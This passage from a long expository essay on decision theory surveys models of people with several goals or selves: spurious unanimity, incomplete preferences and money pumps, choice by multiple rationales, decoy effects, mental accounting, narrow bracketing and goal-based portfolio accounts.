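Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which participants chose streams of rewards for other people who had different discount factors. Three quarters showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that participants could not revise their choices later. The experiment shows that participants compared near and distant rewards differently, but not that they would have abandoned their plans.

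### Selves with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the selves agree on probabilities. If they disagree, following their unanimous advice can be a mistake. Suppose a woman is offered a post abroad that may become permanent or end after a year, and both her selves advise her to accept. Her ambitious self wants a permanent post and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of getting one. Her home-loving self would enjoy a year away as long as she came back, and thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the post will become permanent.

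| | Post becomes permanent | Post ends after a year | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to ambitious self | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Utility to home-loving self | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each self expects a utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 from going, so both want to go. But if she goes, their utilities will add up to 0 whatever happens. If she gives her selves equal weight and uses the same probability for both, whatever it is, she should stay at home.

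The economist Philippe Mongin called agreement of this kind "spurious unanimity". In 1995, he proved that if the selves differ in both beliefs and tastes, the whole person usually cannot maximise expected utility while respecting unanimity unless she adopts the preferences of one self. Jackson and Yariv point out that their theorem is similar, with dates in place of uncertain events and discount factors in place of probabilities.

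Pitis suggests judging all the goals by the same probabilities, such as the decision-maker's best estimates. In the example, the woman would form one view about the post and then judge how well each outcome serves her two goals. Using the same probabilities is easier to justify for one person than for a group, because one person's selves share their evidence.

Soklakov's method for designing investments infers beliefs separately for each product, so it does not impose a single set of beliefs in this way. One product might make sense for an investor who expects share prices to rise, and another for an investor who expects them to fall. Buying either one purely as an investment can be rational, but no single set of beliefs justifies buying both. Mongin's theorem therefore gives a precise example of how parts that are each rational can be inconsistent when combined.

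### Goals with no exchange rate

A weighted sum also needs an exchange rate between goals, which a person may not have if one goal always comes first, as fuel efficiency did for Helen, the car buyer. A parent might likewise put her sick child's chance of survival before any cost. Economists call this a lexicographic ranking, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. It violates the continuity axiom, and in 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory without it. The parent's preferences can still satisfy the other axioms, but representing them takes a list of utilities, compared in order, instead of a single number.

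This parent's choices are consistent but extreme. She would give up everything she owns to improve her child's chances by one in a billion. A parent who ignored such tiny differences would seem more reasonable, but she would be using the same rule as Tversky's employer, and her choices could form a cycle.

A person may also lack an exchange rate between two goals because she has no settled view of how they compare. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from indifference in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Someone might be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but have no view of how justice compares with mercy.

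A person's choices can sometimes show whether they rank two options equally or do not rank them at all. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, repeat an example from Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok in which Mrs Watson rents a film for her two children. Suppose the films are a cartoon, a comedy and a western. Alice likes them in that order, while Tom prefers the western to the cartoon and the cartoon to the comedy. Because the children disagree about the western, Mrs Watson tosses a coin when choosing between it and either of the other films. If she did this because she ranked both films equal to the western, she would also rank them equal to each other. But she always picks the cartoon over the comedy, as both children prefer it. The coin toss therefore shows that she does not rank the western against the other two.

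People who cannot compare two options may also choose neither. Alcantud and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia and found two attractive ones on sale. He couldn't decide between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either one if the other hadn't been there.

Robert Aumann, who doubted the completeness axiom, showed in 1962 how to do without it. His utility function agrees with every preference a person has, but it also ranks options that she leaves unranked. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a more exact description by representing a person with a set of utility functions. She prefers one gamble to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. When the functions disagree, she has no preference, though she might still adopt a rule for choosing, such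 as following the most cautious function.

A version of Harsanyi's theorem also holds without completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) proved in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* that a combined ranking which respects unanimous indifference is still a linear combination of the individual rankings, in a more general mathematical sense. A person can therefore combine her goals systematically even if she cannot compare every pair of options.

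### Can a money pump exploit incomplete preferences?

The money pump is the usual argument that a rational person should not have gaps in her preferences. Suppose the job seeker cannot decide whether to weight pay, free time and interest at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 or at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The fourth job in the table, A−, is the same as A except that it scores 9.8 for pay instead of 10.

| | Total by first weights | Total by second weights |
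|---|---|---|
| Job A | 6.80 | 5.20 |
| Job A− | 6.70 | 5.14 |
| Job B | 6.40 | 7.20 |

She prefers A to A− because it has a higher total under both sets of weights. But the two sets rank B differently against both A and A−, so she has no preference between B and either of them. If she is offered A, she may swap it for B, since she doesn't think B is worse. She may then swap B for A− for the same reason, and end up with A− when she could have kept A.

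This argument is weaker than the money pump against cyclic preferences. Someone with cyclic preferences prefers each swap and will even pay for it, but the job seeker has no positive reason to make either of her swaps. She can also protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already passed up. After swapping A for B, she would refuse A− and keep B. She loses nothing by following this rule, and she can still choose either A or B.

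Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends a money-pump argument against incomplete preferences. He argues that a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen. Suppose a second job seeker has the same preferences but started with B and was never offered A. She may accept A−, while the first job seeker must refuse it, although both now face the same two jobs. If the past gives no reason to choose differently, the first job seeker may also accept A−, and the rule does not protect her from the money pump.

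Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that a person can have good reason to take her earlier choices into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses people whose separate decisions serve their lasting concerns badly. The job seeker's preference for A over A− is such a concern, and she can act on it only if she remembers that she gave up A. Philosophers have not settled whether rationality allows her to take that past choice into account. But incomplete preferences need not lead to a loss if a person lets her past choices limit her later ones. No single utility function for the jobs could then predict whether she will refuse A−, because that depends on whether she was once offered A.

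## When different goals govern different choices

A job seeker who cannot settle on weights for pay, free time and interest might instead base some choices on pay alone and others on free time alone. Each choice would then be the best by some ranking, even if no single ranking fitted them all. This arrangement seems closest to what Soklakov means by multiple rationality. The idea is hard to test, because a switch of goals can explain almost anything a person does.

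### The diner and the frog's legs

The standard example comes from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). In the version in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002), a diner picks chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also includes frog's legs.

His choices violate a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is largely unrelated to the independence axiom for gambles. It requires that if a person picks an option from a menu, she still picks it when other options are removed. If she picks exactly one option from every possible menu, her choices fit a single ranking if and only if they meet this condition.

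Two rankings can explain the diner's choices, one that puts chicken first when there are no frog's legs and another that puts steak first when there are. But he need not have two goals. Sen suggested that the diner learns about the restaurant from its menu, since a restaurant that serves frog's legs probably has a good kitchen. Suppose his utility is 10 for a good steak, 0 for a bad steak and 6 for chicken in any restaurant. If he thinks the chance of a good steak is 0.5 in an ordinary restaurant and 0.8 in one with frog's legs, the expected utility of ordering steak is 5 in the first and 8 in the second. He therefore maximises expected utility by ordering chicken in the first and steak in the second, even though only his beliefs about the steak differ between them.

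### Enough rankings explain any choices

Kalai and colleagues call each ranking of the options a rationale. A set of rationales explains a person's choices if, for every menu, the option she picks is the best one according to at least one of them. Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 rationales are always enough to explain choices among N options, whatever she picks.

To prove this, suppose the dishes are chicken, steak, fish and pasta, and she does not pick pasta from the full menu. We write three rankings, headed by chicken, steak and fish, with pasta second in each. When she picks chicken, steak or fish, the ranking headed by that dish explains her choice. When she picks pasta, some other dish must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by that dish explains her choice because pasta is the best of what is left.

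With four dishes, there are 20,736 ways to pick one dish from every menu of two or more. A single ranking can produce only 24 of these patterns. Three rankings can explain all of them, including the choices of someone who picks by rolling a die. The claim that a person has several goals therefore rules out no pattern of choices unless we limit how many goals she has or how she switches between them. The same problem arises if we allow her a separate budget for each goal.

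Kalai and colleagues accept this, and propose that an explanation is worth less the more rationales it needs. They also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rationales can explain falls towards zero. If two rationales explained all of someone's choices among twenty options, that would be real evidence of a pattern.

The number of rationales needed to explain a person's choices is not a count of her goals. One donor might do the most moral thing available unless it costs her too much, in which case she does what she prefers. She gives £10 when the options are £10 or nothing, but when £500 is also an option, she finds it too expensive and gives nothing. Explaining her choices takes two rationales. Another donor might follow morality only when she can do something substantial, and otherwise do what she prefers. She gives £500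 if asked for it, but nothing if the most she can give is £10. She has the same two goals as the first donor, but a single ranking explains all her choices, with £500 first, nothing second and £10 last.

The count can also be too high. If there are eight slices of cake, it takes three rankings to explain the choices of a polite guest who always takes the second-largest, and none of the three is about politeness. If there are 100 candidates on a left-right scale, it takes at least 41 rankings to explain the choices of a voter who always picks the middle one. Kalai and colleagues think it is better to explain this voter as balancing two opposed rationales in every choice.

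### Goals in a fixed order

One way to make the idea testable is to fix the order in which goals apply. In Manzini and Mariotti's model (*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, 2007), a person uses one goal to draw up a shortlist and another to choose from it, always in the same order.

Their example is a commuter with three routes to work. She first rules out any route with clearly more traffic than another available route, then takes the shortest of the rest. Route C is the shortest and B the longest. B has less traffic than C, but she finds it hard to compare the traffic on any other pair.

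| Routes open | Ruled out by traffic | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | A |
| B and C | C | B |
| A and C | None | C |
| A, B and C | C | A |

She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Majority voting can produce similar cycles, but here each goal has a fixed role.

The same method can produce present bias in someone with a constant discount factor. Suppose her factor is 0.7, and she chooses the reward with the higher discounted value unless the two values are within 0.5 of each other, in which case she chooses the larger reward. A reward of 10 now is worth 10 and a reward of 13 next period is worth 9.1, so she takes the 10. If both rewards are ten periods further away, they are worth 0.28 and 0.26. These values are within 0.5 of each other, so she plans to wait for the 13. Jackson and Yariv explained the same pattern with two selves, one more patient than the other.

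Manzini and Mariotti proved that choices fit a two-step procedure if and only if they meet two conditions. The first, which they call Expansion, requires that an option picked from each of two menus is also picked from the two menus combined. The second limits how a menu can change a preference. Suppose a diner picks steak when the only dishes are steak and fish, and also when the menu adds a long list of pizzas. He must then not pick fish when the menu adds only some of those pizzas.

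Under these conditions, someone who chooses B over A and B over C must also choose B when all three are available. For each rival, the first goal that separates it from B must favour B, so no goal can eliminate B. Luce and Raiffa's diner prefers chicken to steak and presumably to frog's legs, but orders steak when all three are on the menu, so no fixed sequence of goals, however long, can explain his choices.

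### Limiting the number of selves

Models can also explain too much when goals act together rather than taking turns. In Ambrus and Rozen (2015), *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, the preferences of several selves combine to produce each decision. Without a limit on the number of selves, such a model typically has no testable implications, even if the researcher knows exactly how the preferences combine. Ambrus and Rozen measure a person's irrationality by counting violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and show that the number of violations a model is guaranteed to be able to explain increases linearly with the number of selves.

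The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions, such as a person who adds up her selves' utilities with fixed weights. She has a single ranking of the options, so one violation of consistency refutes the theory, however many selves she has. The result is a problem for theories in which each self's influence can vary with the menu. For those theories, Ambrus and Rozen stress the need for reliable information about the number of selves, which has to come from something other than the choices.

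Another approach gives each of a person's rankings a vote on every menu. In the model of Alcantud and colleagues, an option is acceptable if more than a certain share of the rankings vote for it. The model is testable because an option that is acceptable in a large menu must remain acceptable in every smaller menu that includes it. But the test is the same whether an option needs one vote or a majority, so we cannot tell from a person's choices alone which rule she uses.

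### Two preferences that share control

*Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) models a person who has only two preferences and chooses from any given menu using just one of them. The choices this model rules out depend on its rule for switching between the two preferences.

A parent might let a child choose from short lists and take over when the list gets longer. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi call their version of this rule monotone ownership. Control can pass from one preference to the other as a menu grows, but not back as it grows further. They proved that choices fit this rule if and only if they satisfy a condition called Weak-alpha. When options are added to a menu in steps, consistency fails at a step if the person now picks something she could have picked before but didn't. Weak-alpha allows this at most once in any such sequence of menus.

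| Films on offer | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon, western | Cartoon | Cartoon |
| Cartoon, western, comedy | Western | Western |
| Cartoon, western, comedy, documentary | Western | Cartoon |

In the pattern that Weak-alpha forbids, the family switches from the cartoon to the western and then back to the cartoon, so consistency fails twice. Two preferences could still explain these choices if control passed back to the child. A violation of Weak-alpha is therefore evidence against this rule for sharing control, but not against the idea that a person has two preferences. The diner satisfies Weak-alpha because he switches only once, when frog's legs are added to the menu.

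Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also consider a rule under which one preference controls every choice between two options, while either preference may control choices from larger menus. Pairwise choices then cannot form a cycle, so the rule cannot describe the commuter. An observer can identify the preference that controls pairs directly from the pairwise choices.

The diner's choices fit two preferences but no fixed order of goals. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi show that choices can also fit a fixed order of goals but not two preferences. A traveller choosing a hotel can illustrate their abstract example. More expensive hotels are more comfortable, but she rules out any that costs over £50 more than another one on offer. She then picks the most comfortable of the rest.

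| Prices of hotels on offer | Ruled out by price | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| £150, £130, £110 | None | £150 |
| £150, £130, £110, £90 | £150 | £130 |
| £150, £130, £110, £90, £70 | £150, £130 | £110 |

All three hotels she picks were available every time, so no single ranking can explain any two of these choices. An observer who assumed that one ranking determined each choice would need three rankings, although she has only two goals and never changes how she uses them.

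### Decoys and compromises

Under Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's last rule, the two selves' preferences determine which self controls the choice. Each self has a favourite option, and the person picks the favourite that ranks higher in the other self's preferences. If the two favourites tie, she may pick either.

Suppose the job seeker cares only about pay and free time. Job A pays better than job B but leaves less free time. If these are the only two jobs on offer, her pay self ranks A first and her free-time self ranks B first, so the result is a tie. Now add job C, which is worse than B on both goals but leaves more free time than A. The pay self ranks B second out of three, while the free-time self ranks A last. Adding C therefore leads her to pick B, even though neither self would pick C.

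Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. In the usual design, some people choose between two options, and others also see a decoy that is worse than one option in every respect but better than the other in at least one. The effect occurs if the decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it in every respect. In 1989, Itamar Simonson described a related compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes.

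According to de Clippel and Eliaz's *Reason-based choice*, both effects could come from bargaining between a person's selves. In their model, two selves each rank the options, and the person picks the option whose lower rank is highest. This favours job B when C is on offer. It also favours a middle option that both selves rank second over extremes that one self ranks first and the other last. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's rule never selects that middle option, because neither self ranks it first. The compromise effect is therefore evidence that people balance goals within a choice. A model in which goals take turns could explain the effect only if one of the rankings already put the middle option first.

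The attraction effect has proved less dependable than the early studies suggested. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce it, using 23 kinds of product, and obtained only 11 reliable effects. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued in *The Limits of Attraction* that it may be limited to options described with numbers. Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that a decoy will do little if people have stronger reasons for their choice or don't notice that one option beats it. Simonson maintains that well-designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is one of the features.

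Numbers may matter less than whether people can see one option as having more of something. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, found a robust attraction effect when pictures showed differences of amount, such as the volume of a bottle. When the differences were of kind, such as the bottle's colour, the effect reversed and decoys drove people away from the option they resembled. The experiments involved over 10,000 adults, so small samples are unlikely to explain the reversal. Neither the bargaining model nor Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's rule predicts this reversal if people see the decoy as worse.

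Other experiments found strong attraction and compromise effects when the features had different units, such as processor speed and memory, but mostly found none when both features were quality ratings on the same scale. This suggests that context matters most when people have no obvious way to trade one feature off against the other. But the effects could also come from perception, since an option may look better beside a worse one, much as a circle looks larger among small circles. A decoy can therefore change a person's choice without changing which goal governs it.

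### Progress and excuses

People may also switch goals because of what they have already done. In experiments reported in 2005 by the psychologist Ayelet Fishbach and the marketing researcher Ravi Dhar, dieters who felt they had made more progress towards their ideal weight were more likely to choose a chocolate bar over an apple. Progress on one goal seemed to free them to pursue another. But when people saw their past efforts as a sign of commitment to a goal, they were more likely to keep pursuing it.

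If each pound lost matters less as a dieter approaches her target, a fixed utility function for weight and pleasure predicts that she will indulge more as she makes progress. The effect of progress alone can therefore be explained without assuming that different goals govern her choices at different times. The effect of commitment is harder to explain with a fixed utility function, because the same past effort can lead to opposite choices depending on how she thinks about it.

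A switch between goals can also be an excuse. In a 1979 experiment by Melvin Snyder and colleagues, people chose whether to watch a film in an empty room or in one with a person in a wheelchair. Most chose the empty room when the two rooms showed different films, but not when they showed the same one.

Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, explains this with one stable preference and a set of respectable excuses. The person wants to sit alone, but will choose only what some decent person might choose. A decent person might prefer either film, so she has an excuse to avoid the stranger only if the films differ. Her real preference is the same in both cases, though an observer might think that taste in films governs one choice and kindness the other.

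An experiment by Haisley and Weber supports this account. Participants tended to share money fairly when the selfish option gave a stranger a lottery with known odds. They were more selfish when the odds were unknown, as if they thought the stranger might like the uncertainty. But participants who had just chosen between the two lotteries and shown that they preferred known odds tended not to become more selfish, because their earlier choice had taken away this excuse.

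People also make excuses for past decisions. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, consider a fan who paid $100 for a basketball ticket and then faces a snowstorm. The game is worth $180 to him, but the drive would be as bad as losing $200, so he would be better off staying at home. But if he convinces himself that the game is worth $300, buying the ticket no longer looks like a mistake. He goes if he cares enough about feeling justified. He would not spend another $20 to use a worthless financial contract he had already paid for, because no plausible taste makes losing more money attractive.

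The theory predicts something new only because it limits the tastes the fan can adopt. If he could convince himself that he didn't care what happened, he would have nothing to justify and would stay at home. Ridout's model also needs limits, such as the assumption that no decent person would avoid the stranger when the films are the same. With these limits, three options can be enough to refute the model.

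### Finding out which goals are in charge

The usual philosophical explanation of action has a similar gap. A woman goes to the kitchen because she wants a drink and believes there is one in the fridge. But she also wants to finish a letter, and if she had stayed at her desk, that desire would have explained what she did just as well. We cannot tell from her beliefs and desires which of her goals guides a given decision, or whether several guide it together.

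*Individuals’ Decisions in the Presence of Multiple Goals* (Dellaert, Swait and colleagues, 2017) proposes a framework that could help researchers estimate this from choices. The framework separates how well each option serves each goal from the person's strategy for using the goals. The strategy determines which goals are active, and whether she tries to achieve each one as fully as possible or only to a minimum level. She may choose her strategy before she looks at any options. In this example, with invented scores out of 10, three strategies lead to three different desserts.

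| | Taste | Health | Strategy that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate mousse | 10 | 1 | Best taste |
| Sorbet | 8 | 5 | Best taste with a health score of at least 5 |
| Fruit salad | 6 | 8 | Highest total |

She may have chosen the mousse because she ignored health, or because she added up weighted scores for taste and health and gave taste a large enough weight. To distinguish the strategies, we would need to vary the desserts. Someone with a strict minimum for health should reject any dessert below it, however delicious, whereas someone who adds up weighted scores would accept a less healthy dessert if it tasted sufficiently better.

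The framework also allows people to revise their goals when the options are poor. A person looking for a spouse, for example, may settle for short-term relationships if few suitable partners live nearby. This is realistic, but it brings back the problem Kalai and colleagues identified, that a model will fit any set of choices if goals can change with every menu.

Forecasting new choices is a better test of a model than fitting old ones. Joffre Swait and colleagues estimated a goal-based model from choices between hypothetical digital cameras and used it to forecast how other people would choose between real ones. It forecast markedly better than a standard model that divides people into groups with different preferences. Dellaert and colleagues regard this as encouraging early evidence. The result suggests that modelling goals can improve predictions, but it doesn't show that the buyers consciously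 chose a strategy, since a more flexible utility function might have predicted their choices equally well.

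## When each goal has its own budget

Many people set aside money for each of their goals, such as rent, holidays and retirement, and manage each sum separately. Of all the ways to pursue several goals, this comes closest to being rational about each one separately. It fits Soklakov's claim that expected utility theory can describe one product at a time, since each product would belong to one budget. Whether the budgets make sense together depends on what the person could gain by moving money between them.

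### Savings beside card debt

The economist Richard Thaler called this habit mental accounting. Money is worth the same whatever its label, so in standard theory the label should not affect how people spend it. A survey that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981 suggests that it does. They asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre to see a $10 play. Of those who imagined losing a $10 note on the way, 88 per cent said they would still buy a ticket. Of those who imagined having already bought a ticket and lost it, only 46 per cent said they would buy another. Both losses leave a person $10 poorer, but people seem to count the lost ticket as spending on the play, which makes the play seem to cost $20.

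Separate accounts can be expensive. Suppose a household has £3,000 in savings earning 3 per cent and a £2,000 credit card debt at 20 per cent. Clearing the debt from savings would avoid £400 of interest a year and forgo £60, so the household pays £340 a year to keep the two accounts separate. Economists call this combination of savings and debt the credit card debt puzzle. In 2019, 42 per cent of the US consumers studied in *Credit Card Debt Puzzle* had at least $100 of card debt and at least $100 in cash or bank accounts.

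The household may have a good reason not to clear the card. If its members know they would run it back up to £2,000 within a year, clearing it would leave them with the same debt and far less in savings. The £340 is then the price of protecting their savings from their own spending. Carol Bertaut, Michael Haliassos and Michael Reiter proposed a related explanation in 2009. In their model, an accountant pays the household's bills and a shopper spends up to the card's limit, so the accountant leaves some debt unpaid to reduce what the shopper can spend. The two could be a couple or two selves of one person. Simone Galperti showed in 2019 that spending caps on particular goods can be the best policy for a person with present bias who does not yet know exactly what she will need.

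Other households may be making a mistake. Vihriälä (2025) found that people who regularly pay the minimum on their card bill, or close to it, account for 59 per cent of the cases in which one person holds both savings and card debt. The evidence suggests that people anchor on the minimum, staying near it without working out whether it suits them. The share alone does not prove this, because someone deliberately protecting her savings might also pay the minimum.

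Some of the puzzle arises between partners. Using records from a Finnish bank, Vihriälä found that couples' overlapping savings and debts, relative to income, are 42 per cent higher when partners are counted together than when they are counted individually. If one partner has the savings and the other has the debt, each may be managing their own money well.

A more ordinary explanation is that people need the money for bills. According to *Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, the average person with both card debt and savings owed almost $6,400 and had $5,400 available, but spent $4,171 a month on bills and everyday purchases. People paid more than 80 per cent of the bills, by value, directly from bank accounts. Much of what looks like savings was therefore money for upcoming bills. This leaves the smaller puzzle of why some households keep card debt when they could clear it and still pay their bills.

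### A pair of choices that wastes ten dollars

It is hard to call the household's behaviour a mistake without knowing what its accounts are for. In the same 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman found a case in which people's goals do not matter to that judgement. They asked people to read two choices and then make both.

| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gain $240 | 25% chance of gaining $1,000 |
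| Second choice | Lose $750 | 75% chance of losing $1,000 |

Seventy-three per cent took the certain gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. The next table shows the combined results of this pair of choices and of the opposite pair.

| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain and risky loss | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and certain loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

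The pair that most people rejected pays $10 more at the same odds, so it stochastically dominates the pair they chose. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined gambles directly, everyone took the better one.

Neither choice looks foolish on its own. Many people are cautious about gains and take risks to avoid losses, a pattern Kahneman and Tversky built into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people evaluate gambles. People lose the $10 because they decide each problem without considering how the two combine, which economists call narrow bracketing. Considering the total is called broad bracketing. Both choices concern only money, so a person can lose the $10 without having conflicting goals.

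Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that such losses do not require prospect theory. They can happen to anyone whose dislike of a risk changes when we add the same amount to all its outcomes. Consider a woman who thinks a coin toss for £0 or £100 is as good as a certain £40. With £1,000 more at stake either way, the risk bothers her less, and she thinks a toss for £1,000 or £1,100 is as good as a certain £1,048. We offer her two choices:

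| Certain option | Coin toss | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| £42 | £0 or £100 | The certain £42 |
| £1,046 | £1,000 or £1,100 | The toss |

She ends up with £1,042 or £1,142. The opposite choices would have given her £1,046 or £1,146. Both tosses carry the same risk, a £100 difference between heads and tails. Avoiding it costs her £8 on average in the first choice, where the toss is worth £50, and only £4 in the second, yet she avoids it only in the first. Tversky and Kahneman's participants did the same, paying $10 in the first choice to avoid a risk that they could have avoided for nothing in the second.

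Only people with constant absolute risk aversion are immune. They would give up the same amount to avoid a given risk however much we added to every outcome. The proof assumes only that people prefer more money to less, can rank all the gambles and can name a guaranteed sum that is as good as each, so it also covers people who don't maximise expected utility. Soklakov's investors have a constant R, so each minds a £100 risk less when her budget is larger, and they are not immune if they treat each product's budget as separate. Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that, under expected utility, someone who mostly considers the total but gives a little weight to each choice on its own can still be led into a dominated pair.

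In a laboratory in London, 53 people made Tversky and Kahneman's two choices for real money, in pounds and at a hundredth of the original amounts. Of these, 28 per cent chose the dominated pair and only 11 per cent chose the pair that dominates it. When the stakes were imaginary and a hundred times larger, 54 per cent chose the dominated pair. Another 45 people chose from a list of the four possible combinations, and none of them picked the dominated one. In a survey of the general US population, also with imaginary money, the share choosing the dominated pair fell from 66 per cent to 6 per cent when people saw the combinations.

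Not every dominated choice has this cause. In another problem in the survey, the share of people choosing the dominated combination fell from 50 per cent to 29 per cent when they could see that it was dominated. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for the remaining 29 per cent.

They estimate that people bracketed narrowly in about 89 per cent of the survey decisions. This is higher than the share of dominated choices because a narrow bracketer's tastes can easily lead her to choose a pair that is not dominated. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same utility function, but even if tastes could vary without limit, broad bracketing could explain at most a third of the choices in the part of the survey that allowed this check. Education and skill at mathematics made little difference.

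### Testing for narrow brackets

Tversky and Kahneman's problem can show that someone does not bracket broadly, but not that she brackets narrowly. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments that could reject either broad or narrow bracketing. In one experiment, students divided tokens between two strangers, A and B. One round had two sets of ten tokens. Each token in the first set was worth $1 to either stranger, and each token in the second was worth $1 to A or $1.20 to B.

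| | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Split both sets equally | $10 | $11 |
| Give A the first set and B the second | $10 | $12 |

Splitting each set equally wastes a dollar, even though each split looks fair. Whatever a person thinks about fairness, she can avoid this kind of waste only by giving one of the sets entirely to one stranger. Just 17 of the 102 participants avoided it in this round.

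To test for narrow bracketing, Ellis and Freeman presented the same set of tokens more than once, sometimes alone and sometimes beside another set. A narrow bracketer should divide the set the same way every time. A second, similar experiment used two assets that paid out on different rolls of a die. In a third, people bought imaginary apples and oranges and received money according to a stated formula, so there was no doubt about what they should have wanted.

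Across the three experiments, between 40 and 43 per cent of participants fitted narrow bracketing, and between 0 and 16 per cent fitted broad bracketing. Most of the others fitted neither closely. Ellis and Freeman then looked for the model that best described each person, allowing for how much behaviour each model rules out. Narrow bracketing was best for 74 per cent of people, broad bracketing for 13 per cent, and a model between the two for 6 per cent. The small number in between suggests that most people either consider the total or ignore it. Those who ignore it may not know how to combine the choices, may not realise that doing so would benefit them, or may want to keep the problem simple.

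These results limit what we can learn from a high consistency score. A narrow bracketer can satisfy GARP perfectly in every set of tokens, because she maximises the same utility function each time. Andreoni and Miller paid their dictators for only one decision, so the dictators had no reason to consider their decisions together. The dictators' consistency does not show whether they would have weighed the totals as consistently if all the decisions had counted.

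### Goal accounts that add up

In *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts* (2010), Das, Markowitz and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Markowitz had founded modern portfolio theory in 1952. In that theory, a portfolio is efficient if no other offers a higher expected return for the same standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The investor in their 2010 model has separate accounts for retirement, her children's education and a bequest. For each account, she states a loss she fears and the highest chance she will accept of losing more. She then seeks the highest expected return within that limit.

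| Account | Share of wealth | Limit on risk | Bond | Safer stock | Riskier stock | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 60% | 5% chance of losing over 10% | 54% | 27% | 19% | 10.2% |
| Education | 20% | 15% chance of losing over 5% | 38% | 35% | 27% | 12.2% |
| Bequest | 20% | 20% chance of losing over 15% | −79% | 96% | 83% | 26.4% |
| All three | 100% | None stated | 24% | 42% | 34% | 13.8% |

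The negative figure means that the bequest account sells bonds it does not own (short selling), in effect borrowing money to buy more stocks. The combined portfolio is efficient even though the investor never considers her wealth as a whole. This is because all efficient portfolios are mixtures of the same two funds, one cautious and one bold. Each account holds these funds in its own proportions, so the combined portfolio is also a mixture of the two.

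The result holds only if the investor cares about nothing but the average return and its variance, or if returns are normally distributed. Das and colleagues leave products with option-like payoffs to future work, so the result does not cover many of the products that Soklakov's equations describe. All the accounts must also be able to buy the same assets, and each must be free to sell short. If no account can sell short, the combined portfolio in the example returns 13.31 per cent, while an efficient one with the same risk would return 13.43 per cent. In this case the investor could avoid that small loss, because her three accounts together hold bonds worth 24 per cent of her wealth and the bequest account can borrow from the other two.

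A person must also apply the same beliefs to every account. Suppose the investor from the earlier example, who could buy 50p tickets on a share index rising or falling, puts £100 in each of two accounts. She manages one as if the chance of a rise were 0.6 and the other as if it were 0.4. At an R of 1, the first account will be worth £120 after a rise and £80 after a fall, and the second will be worth £80 after a rise and £120 after a fall. She has £200 either way, as if she had kept her money in cash, and may have paid two sets of fees.

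Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem is consistent with this, because it guarantees only that some pair of choices will cost a narrow bracketer money. In their examples, the narrow bracketer loses money because avoiding the same risk costs more in one choice than in the other. In the portfolio example, all the accounts trade in one market, so avoiding a given risk costs the same in each, and the investor cannot gain by moving risk between them. The household with card debt does face two prices, since it earns 3 per cent on one account and pays 20 per cent on the other, and it would lose nothing by keeping the accounts separate if the rates were equal.

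Goal accounts may even help investors. Das and colleagues argue that people find it easier to say what they need for retirement than to state a single level of risk aversion for all their wealth. In their example, misjudging risk aversion by 20 per cent costs the equivalent of 0.11 to 0.23 percentage points of return a year, which is similar to or more than the cost of banning short sales. However, they assume that people describe their goals more accurately, and their calculations do not test this. Goal accounts also seem useful when investors have to estimate asset returns. In *Portfolio selection with mental accounts and estimation risk*, Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2017) found that portfolios chosen using such accounts did notably better than conventional ones for a wide range of goals.

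An efficient total may still not be the best one for the investor. The 60:20:20 division of her wealth is fixed from the start, as each strategy's budget is in Soklakov's equations. If she has put too little into retirement, managing each of the three accounts well will not correct the shortfall.

### Can we detect hidden accounts?

We rarely know which accounts a person keeps. In *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting*, Blow and Crawford (2026) worked out what we can infer from her purchases alone. In their basic model, she has one utility function over all goods, but divides them into groups and gives each group a budget. The groups are fixed, but their budgets may change over time.

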